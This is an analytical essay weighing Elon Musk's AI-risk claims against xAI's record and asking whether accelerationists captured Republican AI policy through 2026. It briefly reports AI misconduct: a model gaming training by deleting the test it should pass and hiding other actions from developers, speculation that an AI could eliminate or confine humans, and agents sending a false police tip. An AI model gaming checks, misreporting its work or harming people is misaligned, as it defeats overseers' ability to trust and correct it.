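Musk's claim to be the safer builder depends on a theory about what an AI should want. He told Carlson that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", as quoted in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. In February 2026 he gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

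1. xAI's mission, which Grok should share, is to understand the universe.
2. Nobody can understand the universe without existing, so Grok would want intelligence to survive and spread.
3. It would have to be truthful, because a deluded mind doesn't discover new physics.
4. It would be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity, and people are more interesting than rocks. By killing them it would lose all that information and gain very little, perhaps a few more robots.

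He prefers this to teaching an AI a moral code. At xAI's launch he argued that a system trained to follow such a code might end up doing the opposite, whereas physics has no opposite.

The last step is the weakest. Dazed (2023) pointed out that people are extremely curious about nature and have still wiped out species. When Patel asked about chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans could exterminate them but have instead made protected zones for them. That is not very reassuring, since chimpanzees had no say in how much land they kept.

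Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the available matter. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull. Zvi replied that an AI could simply make its robots different from one another. He added that an AI wanting to know where humanity will go could most easily find out by ensuring that it goes nowhere. Even if the AI did keep people because it found them interesting, in the way scientists find laboratory rats interesting, they might not enjoy it.

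Truthfulness doesn't guarantee good aims. Patel gave the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who did rigorous physics for murderous governments. Musk said a scientist trapped in such a system will do physics within it. This seems to concede Patel's point, because the physics still serves the government's purposes.

Patel's most practical objection was about training. Developers reward a model for solving problems, but it can get the reward by cheating, for instance by deleting the test it was supposed to pass. People catch this now, but they may not once the model is designing engines they can't understand. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. But a working rocket shows only that the design was sound, not that the AI told its developers the truth about everything else it did.

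Musk's better suggestion was to build tools for looking inside a model and tracing where a mistake or deception began. He praised Anthropic's work on this and said xAI was working on it too. When Patel asked why xAI didn't greatly expand the effort, Musk began to say that it had several hundred people, then changed the subject to whether they should be called researchers or engineers.

In practice, Grok has sometimes looked for truth by searching for Musk's opinions. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4, Samuel Marks of Anthropic pointed to examples of it doing this before answering political questions, Fortune reported.

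Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He also said he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. So the best outcome he expects is that the machines choose to keep people around, and he has no strong argument that they would.

### An illustration: when racing lowers the risk

Even if Musk would be the safer builder, racing might still be a mistake. Suppose one developer will win, and the chance of catastrophe is *p* if a rival wins and *q* if Musk wins. By racing, he raises his chance of winning by *w*, but he also makes everyone hurry, which adds *r* to the overall risk.

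Racing moves a share *w* of the possible futures from the rivals' risk to his own, which lowers the total risk by *w*(*p* − *q*). It helps only if that is more than the risk it adds:

*w*(*p* − *q*) > *r*

Musk's own estimate of the chance of annihilation is 20 percent. If *p* is 20 percent and his winning would halve it, *q* is 10 percent. If racing raises his chance of winning by 0.2, the benefit is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the risk. The other inputs are invented, but they show how little added risk the argument allows, even on generous assumptions.

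The real value of *w* may well be lower. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called xAI "a complete train wreck". Hoffman helped to fund OpenAI, so he is hardly neutral, but Musk has admitted to his engineers that xAI is behind. Musk had been more hopeful in February, when he told Patel that ideas spread between companies within about six months, so the company that could switch on the most chips would probably lead. He expected that company to be xAI, but he has since rented much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If racing raised his chance of winning by only 0.05, the benefit would fall to half a point.

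The gap between *p* and *q* is even more doubtful. If xAI is only as safe as its rivals, the gap is zero and no added risk is worth taking. If it is less safe, Musk would increase the danger by winning.

The formula leaves out any good he could do without winning, such as using his position in the industry to argue for better rules. That could justify running an AI company, though not obviously one that tries to be first. It also makes his silence on AI safety while in the White House harder to excuse.

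### Resignation

A less flattering possibility is that Musk no longer expects to prevent a disaster. While demonstrating Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I’d at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying", according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

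It was an offhand remark at a product launch, but he said some similar things to Patel seven months later. Patel assumed that AI was the main risk Musk worried about, and Musk said he wasn't sure it was. Musk wanted intelligence and consciousness to spread, "ideally" with humans included. He called himself "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". Zvi concluded that Musk would still prefer humans to survive but is "not all that torn up about it".

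This may follow from an older belief. Musk has often said that humans could be the only intelligent life in the universe, and at Davos in January 2026 he gave this as the reason for all his companies, according to *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026). Someone who believes this might conclude that the worst outcome is a universe with no minds at all. By that standard, a future of machines without people is a partial success, and building AI quickly looks less reckless. This reasoning would also bring Musk closer to the view he says he quarrelled with Larry Page about.

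Resignation could explain why he still warns about AI but no longer does much about the danger. It doesn't explain why he supported SB 1047, because a person who has given up has little reason to ask for audits, though he may have given up later. It also doesn't explain why he told Patel that he would do his best to make things go well.

### Other causes that came first

Musk may care more about other things, such as government spending, immigration and "woke" institutions. Transformer gave this explanation in January 2025, but objected that by his own estimate of the danger, AI should matter far more than everything else. That is true, but people often fail to act on their own estimates.

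His defenders might answer that he was thinking about AI all along. When Patel asked why he had bothered with DOGE if AI was about to make the economy grow enormously, Musk said the United States would certainly go bankrupt without AI and robots, and that he had hoped to slow the bankruptcy to leave "enough time to build the AI and robots". He gave a similar reason for helping elect Trump, saying that America had to stay strong long enough to develop AI and reach other planets, and that an oppressive state "might stamp out our progress in AI and robotics".

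This explanation connects his politics to AI, but not to extinction. He worries that AI might arrive too late or that a government might stop it, which is close to what accelerationists believe. He gave the explanation a year after the events, and may have tidied up his reasons. In the 2024 election, his super PAC campaigned on borders, spending and free speech.

Olson pointed out that Musk built up Tesla to combat climate change and then sided with politicians who oppose electric cars. He put politics before a cause he had championed for years, even though those politicians were bad for Tesla's business. He may have done the same with AI safety.

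Other priorities can explain Musk's silence in Washington much better than they can explain the poor safety record of xAI, the AI company he runs. But he still found time for Stargate and the Gulf deal.

### Money

Musk told Patel that an AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer would give its owner access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". That prospect would give him a reason to avoid rules that delay xAI, and to support rules mainly when they delay others.

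Much of Musk's record looks consistent with xAI's commercial interests. He signed a call for a pause that would not have held xAI back, and in Europe xAI refused copyright rules that could have cost it a lot. In 2025 he tried to get xAI into a deal that would have expanded computing power in the Gulf, which is hard to explain as caution.

Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the earlier years. Musk had no AI product to sell in 2014, and most heads of large technology companies play down the risk of extinction, presumably because talking about it invites regulation. SB 1047, which Musk supported, would have applied to xAI. His purchase of Twitter, which Olson cited in 2024, also suggests that money is not always his first concern.

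He may also have become more commercially motivated as the money at stake grew. In August 2024 xAI was a little over a year old. By the summer of 2026 he was telling SpaceX's staff that AI might make up nearly all of the company's value.

### The quarrel with OpenAI

Rivalry with OpenAI could explain much of the same conduct. In February 2023 Musk complained that OpenAI, which he had meant as a counterweight to Google, had become a closed company that Microsoft effectively controlled. "Not what I intended at all," he wrote. Musk had left OpenAI after a power struggle with Altman, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mollman.

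If Musk were mainly fighting Altman, one would expect him to intervene in AI policy where OpenAI had something to gain, and he did so twice while he was in government. His support for SB 1047 also fits this explanation, because OpenAI opposed the bill. So does his business with Anthropic, OpenAI's strongest competitor. In February 2026 he joked to Patel that Anthropic would turn out to be "misanthropic", but by May SpaceX was renting data centres to Anthropic. Hetzner thought that Musk had put speed before safety in his eagerness to overtake Altman.

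Musk's fear of AI came before the rivalry, so the rivalry can't have caused it. The rivalry also has nothing to do with Colorado's law or the hundreds of millions of dollars he spent on elections. And it is hard to separate from principle, because if Musk sincerely believes that Altman took over a charity meant to protect humanity, that would make him furious with Altman.

The same is true of his break with Page. Olson cites Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk for the claim that an argument about the risks of AI ended their friendship. Musk has now fallen out with two of the most important people in AI, and both times he said they could not be trusted with it. He may have been right about both, and he may also be unable to bear anyone else being in charge.

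### Rules on catastrophe but not on content

Musk might also have believed throughout that governments should regulate catastrophic risks but not what chatbots say. He expressed both ideas at xAI's launch, a year before he endorsed Trump, so he didn't invent this view to please his new allies.

He wanted a regulator that would first study AI, then propose rules, then give companies time to comply. He thought this would probably be worthwhile even if it delayed very advanced AI by six or twelve months. He said that rules on cars and rockets work mainly because a company thinks harder about its decisions when it has to justify them to a regulator. He answered the argument that China would race ahead by describing a recent visit, when he had told Chinese leaders that a superintelligence might end up in charge of their country instead of them. He believed this had persuaded them to regulate.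 At the same event, he called it "incredibly dangerous" to train AI to be politically correct.

This view accounts well for his support for SB 1047, xAI's choice of which chapters of the European code to sign, and its suit against Colorado. But it should also have led him to defend the AI Safety Institute while he was in government, and he is not known to have done so. If he helped stop the testing order in May 2026, which he denies, that would directly contradict this view.

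His view of regulators seems to have changed, too. He told Patel that "maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government" and that the best protection was to limit government's powers. Someone who believes this would be wary of a safety regulator as well as a censor. Yet xAI has promised AI "without ideological constraints" to the military. And when Patel suggested that Musk's companies could refuse to help governments suppress people, Musk said they would have to obey enforceable laws.

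Zvi quotes a Verge article in which two former xAI employees spoke anonymously. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other said Musk wanted a wilder chatbot "because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". Former employees may resent the company, but Musk's reply did little to deny their account. He wrote that safety was everyone's job, not that of "some fake department", and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, though Zvi says both do.

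### The explanations compared

In this table, "fits" means the explanation would lead one to expect the fact, "against" means it would lead one to expect the opposite, and a dash means neither.

| Explanation | Warned about AI from 2014 | Backed SB 1047 | Silent on AI safety in government | Sought a share of the Gulf deal | xAI's poor safety grades | xAI's suits against state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
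| Better him than others | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits | Against | – |
| Resignation | – | Against | Fits | – | Fits | – |
| Other causes came first | – | – | Fits | Against | – | Fits |
| Commercial interest | Against | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rivalry with OpenAI | – | Fits | – | Fits | – | – |
| Rules on catastrophe only | Fits | Fits | Against | – | Against | Fits |

Commercial interest explains what Musk has done since 2025 better than what he did before. The reverse is roughly true of the two explanations that credit him with acting on his fear. This suggests that his motives changed, or that the same motives led him to act differently once he had more to lose.

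Several of these explanations can't yet be told apart. Resignation and other priorities would both explain his silence, and only Musk knows which it was. Commercial interest and rivalry usually predict the same behavior because OpenAI is both a competitor and a personal enemy. Commercial interest is also hard to separate from a principled objection to rules on content, since those rules are often expensive for xAI. A federal law that imposed SB 1047's duties on xAI today would be a good test, if he took a public position on it.

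It is also hard to tell whether Musk is racing to build AI because he thinks he is the safest builder or just because he wants to win, since he would call himself the safest either way. xAI's safety record is evidence against that claim, but he could sincerely but wrongly believe he is careful.

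## Did accelerationism capture the right? Posts, votes and polls

Whether accelerationists captured the right depends only partly on Musk, because other people held most of the jobs in AI policy and cast the votes on it. In 2025, accelerationists got many of the appointments they wanted and several favourable orders from Trump. But they lost their most important vote in Congress by 99 to 1, and Republican voters seem to want more AI regulation than accelerationists do.

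### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

In April 2025 UnHerd argued that accelerationists "now have the most power over the White House’s AI policy". It attributed this mostly to access. It said that senators visiting Silicon Valley commonly stop first at a fundraising dinner given by Andreessen or Sacks, and that policymakers who want expert advice on AI often get it from company lobbyists. In UnHerd's view, national security hawks saw the future more clearly than the accelerationists did.

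Two months later, Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, made a much broader claim in Tech Policy Press. He called Trump "a vehicle for techno-accelerationism" and counted Musk's work at DOGE as part of the project. But he defined accelerationism as hastening the collapse of existing institutions, which could describe almost any rapid change in government, whether or not it affects how fast companies build AI. He also thought its supporters assumed that machines will eventually rule humanity. That description only partly fits Musk, who seems to expect this outcome but has warned about it for years.

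Some critics go further and blame e/acc itself. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the blogger arcanistzed wrote in *Effective Accelerationism Has Joined the Culture War* that the movement had "found its way inside the White House". Showing that officials there share e/acc's dislike of regulation is much easier than showing that they got it from e/acc.

On the other side, 404 Media thought accelerationists had badly damaged their own cause by backing Trump. Platformer had warned in 2024 that e/acc supporters were getting closer to the White House. But in spring 2026, when officials were planning safety evaluations of frontier models, its article *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* referred to "accelerationists’ declining influence". Platformer expected a push for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and thought a ban on state AI laws was now even less likely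 to pass.

Platformer's conclusion may have been premature, because Sacks got the order on evaluations postponed in May. In October, founders and investors in San Francisco didn't behave as if they had lost. Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an Associated Press report, describes them as "ebullient" about the White House's position on AI rules at a week of industry events, including some organised by Andreessen's firm.

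### Who held the posts

Sacks was the most important appointment, and he had opposed AI "doomers" well before entering government. When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists. Sacks called for Altman to get his job back, and Fortune (2023) described him as seeming to speak for a Valley that was tired of doomers. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) calls him a prominent "accelerationist" who believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation.

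Sriram Krishnan's link to accelerationism is weaker. He had been an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, but that doesn't prove he shares all of Andreessen's ideas. He and Sacks produced the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Fortune (2025), and that suggests he agrees with much of the policy.

Andreessen is much closer to e/acc. He put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), called the movement's founder a "patron saint of techno-optimism". In August 2025 his firm promoted a podcast in which he discusses e/acc's roots in thermodynamics (Andreessen and Ellis, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, 2025). But his formal role is small. He advises Trump on science and technology, which gives him access but no authority to sign or enforce anything.

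The New Atlantis says e/acc had also caught the attention of Jim O'Neill, another future official. Trump made him deputy health secretary, a job with little influence over AI rules. So the officials who ran AI policy had ties to accelerationism in the ordinary sense of building fast and regulating little, while most of the men with known links to e/acc held other jobs or were only advisers.

Accelerationists' hold on these posts had weakened by mid-2026. Sacks left his job as AI czar in March for a place on the president's council of science advisers. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Krishnan was preparing to leave too and that influence was passing to a broader group, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been leading much of the response to Anthropic's Mythos model.

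The people who remained disagreed with one another. Semafor counted officials at the National Economic Council among the "accelerationist crowd", but in May the council's director, Kevin Hassett, suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Kahn reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked Hassett. A week or so later Sacks, who no longer had the job, persuaded Trump to postpone even a voluntary system. Official posts are therefore a poor guide to who had influence in 2026.

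### The reasons officials give

No important order from Trump appeals to thermodynamics or to the spread of machine intelligence through the universe. The official case for speed is more ordinary: America must stay ahead of China, AI will bring jobs and growth, and AI must not have a left-wing bias.

Trump's January 2025 order on AI said that the country should keep its "global AI dominance" and that AI systems should be free from ideological bias. He signed three more orders with the Action Plan that July. One was meant to speed up permits for data centres, another to promote exports of American AI, and the third to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. An accelerationist would welcome the first two but has no particular reason to want officials to judge a chatbot's politics.

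Vice President Vance has given both accelerationist and populist reasons for opposing regulation. At the event for the Action Plan he said, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." In September 2026, when several AI companies were asking for more oversight, he told reporters that their request felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Korea Times. He seemed to suspect that the largest companies wanted rules for their own benefit. Bannon's listeners also distrust those companies, but most think the government should control the companies more.

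The argument from China is the hardest to classify. Accelerationists use it constantly, but security hawks can use it too, and the two groups should disagree about selling China the chips it needs to catch up. In December 2025 Sacks defended a single national rulebook for AI, arguing that state laws would let China "race ahead". That same week Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to Chinese customers. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column, concluded that China was a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell to it.

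If beating China were the main reason for the administration's policy, one would expect it to be more cautious about the chip sales, although there is a reasonable argument that Chinese companies might otherwise develop better chips of their own. The administration has been more consistent in supporting deregulation than in its official reasons for it.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The best test of whether accelerationists controlled the right came in the summer of 2025, when they asked Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI laws that many other Republicans did not want. The ban was part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House had passed by a single vote in May. Sacks supported the ban, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, championed it in the Senate.

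Cruz had to rewrite the ban because the Senate was using a special procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. He therefore tied the ban to funding, so that states wanting a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing most of their AI laws.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the Republican opposition to the ban. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years to protect children online. Hawley opposed the ban too, Bannon campaigned against it on his podcast, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it.

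On 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz under which the ban would last five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions would only cover laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that critics thought would make them nearly useless. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, in proposing to remove the ban.

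Before dawn on 1 July, during an overnight session on amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The result makes the opposition look more united than it was, and it doesn't show that 52 Republican senators were against the tech right. A few days earlier, the ban had enough support for Republican leaders to keep it in their most important bill. When Blackburn abandoned the compromise, senators who liked the ban had little reason to annoy their governors by voting for a ban that was going to fail. Many were also tired and wanted to pass the tax bill that day.

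Even so, this is strong evidence that accelerationists did not control the whole party. They had the White House's AI adviser, a powerful committee chairman and a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass, but a few determined populists, backed by the Democrats and many governors, beat them.

### What Trump did without Congress

Accelerationists then had more success with Trump than with legislators.

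- **December 2025:** Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up. Trump signed his order telling the Justice Department to sue states instead.
- **May and June 2026:** Trump postponed the order on testing frontier models after Sacks objected, then signed a version with a shorter period for tests.
- **September 2026:** Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies, including Musk's.

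Trump stated his position most clearly on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower progress and Musk told him he was right. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He also warned voters not to kill the "Golden Goose", his term for AI and data centres.

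Trump was defending his own freedom to intervene, even though the statement sounds like what an accelerationist would want a president to say. That freedom suits accelerationists as long as he usually chooses not to use it. But in the same post he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. It had reportedly prevented Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. A consistent accelerationist should dislike this at least as much as a published rule, because a company can plan around a rule but can't easily predict what a president will object to.

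Trump's administration has made other exceptions. Semafor reported in May that the White House had let OpenAI seek AI rules from the states despite Trump's December order. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip to a police website, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing such problems was "not optional". The White House did not identify an AI law that required this, but a company that depends on government goodwill would be unwise to ignore the demand.

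The accelerationists have therefore mostly won disputes that Trump decides and mostly lost those in which they need votes. At most, they captured the president, who can change his mind, as he did within two weeks over the testing order.

### What Republican voters want

The most relevant poll of Republicans is the Future of Life Institute's, published on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed the testing order. In it, 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government safety tests of AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatened national security. Kahn, who reported the results, does not give the exact questions or the sample size.

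The missing details matter because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose checking whether something is safe. The institute, which campaigns for such tests, might have got a lower figure if its question had mentioned delays, costs or China. But even if a better question cut the 79 percent by a quarter, a majority would remain, and Kahn notes that repeated polls have found most Republicans worried about AI's effects on jobs, education and children.

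Populist leaders have asked for stricter rules than Trump was willing to consider. That same week, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before companies release them. Humans First, the conservative group behind the letter, wanted approval to be compulsory. Hawley has since backed a national moratorium on new data centres, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026). DeSantis proposed his own AI protections for Florida in December 2025, a week before Trump's order against such laws.

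Republican legislators are somewhere in between. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (a sceptic) to 5 (a "booster"). *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If accelerationists had won over Republicans in Congress, the gap on regulation and safety would probably be larger, though a score that mixes votes with public statements can obscure differences.

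### AI in the November 2026 elections

It's difficult to say how much AI contributed to the Republicans' defeat in November 2026. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1 percent of voters in his post-election survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But Mathis cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI data centres a "major" factor.

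These results conflict less than they appear to. Buchanan's question seems to have made people choose the main reason for their vote, and very few would put AI ahead of the cost of living or a war. The exit poll probably exaggerates how many votes AI changed, because a person can call many things a major factor. Buchanan's figure leaves out voters for whom AI was one grievance among several.

Local ballots are more specific. Voters in 41 places decided on measures about data centres and similar developments, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Newsweek's panel that Democratic and Republican areas differed little. But 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and some only required an approval or changed zoning rules, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. The institute favours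 free markets and is sympathetic to the industry, but its point is fair. Voters can also oppose a noisy building next door without wanting to slow AI down.

Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the winners were boosters too. Many of those who lost held competitive seats in a very bad year for their party, and might have lost whatever they had said about AI.

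The South Carolina Senate race is a better example. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, attacked the Republican senator Darline Graham as "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Miller and colleagues reported that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million to help Graham. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told them that the party's "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

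Conservatives began to argue about the tech alliance almost immediately. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost the argument and should write Trump's accord into law. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, said the party should distance itself from Musk, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Financial Times report that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, accused Republicans of gambling on AI money and ignoring their own voters.

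Losing sides often look for someone to blame, and most of these critics already disliked the alliance before the election. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that the Iran war and its domestic effects mattered most to voters, although the party's links to "runaway AI" hadn't helped. But if accelerationists had persuaded the right and not just its president, more people would probably have defended them after the election.

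### Musk and e/acc

Musk doesn't appear to have said publicly what he thinks of e/acc as a movement. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, the December 2023 profile that identified e/acc's founder as Guillaume Verdon, reports that Musk praised Verdon's memes with three fire emojis. This is weak evidence that Musk supports e/acc, since he reacts to a great many posts and people can enjoy a joke without adopting the philosophy behind it.

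Verdon approves of people like Musk having power. Later that month, when asked about billionaires on a podcast, he said he was for them and compared their influence to "proof-of-stake voting", Fortune (2023) reported. In a cryptocurrency that uses proof of stake, people who put up more coins get more say in approving transactions. He seems to have meant that people with more invested in the future should have more control over it.

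The two men are far apart on the risk of extinction. Verdon gives an existential catastrophe from AI a "zero or near zero probability", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Musk usually puts it at 10 to 20 percent, which would make racing to build AI a gamble with everyone's life. Almost any delay would be a waste if Verdon is right.

Musk and e/acc are closer on what they hope for. Both want intelligence to spread to other planets and to use much more energy, and Musk's remark about humanity as a "biological bootloader" could have come from an e/acc account. *Muskian Futurism*, by the academics James and Will Ranger, describes the ideas around Musk as a "dangerous technocratic accelerationism". It also emphasises his pursuit of self-interest and treats his outlook as a mixture of several ideologies. Calling it a mixture seems more accurate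 than calling him a member of e/acc, because he shares the movement's ambitions but rejects its estimate of the danger. Even so, xAI now builds at the speed the movement would recommend.

### Three readings of his case

Elon Musk, the coalition's largest donor, says AI might kill everyone. If accelerationists controlled the right, it would be odd for the right to depend so heavily on a man who rejects their central claim about risk. UnHerd assumed something similar when it asked whether he was a moderating influence in the White House.

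Musk's fear of AI counts against capture only if it affected what the coalition did, and there is little sign that it did. A faction can safely tolerate a donor who disagrees with it as long as he keeps giving and doesn't insist on getting his way. Trump dismissed guardrails two days after Musk endorsed slower progress. Nine days after that, Musk gave $83 million to help elect a Republican senator.

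Musk's case seems to confirm that accelerationism captured the right. He had money, fame, an office in the White House and a long record of warnings about AI, and federal policy still moved away from caution. If he couldn't stop the accelerationists, presumably nobody else on the right could.

This reading assumes that Musk tried to argue against the accelerationists. His known interventions during his months in government concerned OpenAI's deals, and by his own account he didn't know what was in the testing order. If he never made the argument, accelerationists can't have defeated it. He may have kept quiet because he expected to lose, which would be a subtler sign of their power. But the same could be said of anyone who stayed silent, so that explanation needs independent evidence, such as a colleague who heard him say it. Blackburn's success also shows that a Republican willing to fight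 could win.

Technology companies may simply have got policies that made them money, without any ideology capturing the right. On this reading, Musk's fear of extinction and Andreessen's optimism hardly matter, because both men own or invest in AI companies and benefit from light rules. This would explain the chip sales to China, which fit badly with the official argument about winning a race. It would also explain Musk's attempt to get xAI into the Gulf deal and xAI's suit against Colorado.

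This reading needs cases where interest and ideology conflict and interest wins. In May 2026 they did conflict to some extent, and interest doesn't clearly explain the result. Sacks stopped the testing order even though OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most at stake, favoured it, and Semafor's sources gave some of the credit to officials who were already accelerationists. Sacks is an investor and other companies disliked the order, but if those interests count too, "companies' interests" would have explained either outcome.

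A mixed account seems more plausible. The companies and their investors supplied money and access, and accelerationism gave officials a reason to think that what these donors wanted was good for the country. That would explain why the administration rarely needed bribing or persuading, and why it made exceptions when a powerful company or Trump himself wanted one. Musk's conduct since 2025 fits an explanation based on business interests better than either of the others, but he is one man with an unusual number of businesses, and it would be rash to infer Sacks's motives from his.

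Spicer's proposal could help distinguish self-interest from ideology. If Congress tried to turn the accord into law, a company that had already hired its auditors might well accept it, especially in exchange for an end to state rules. A committed accelerationist would still have to object to compulsory audits.
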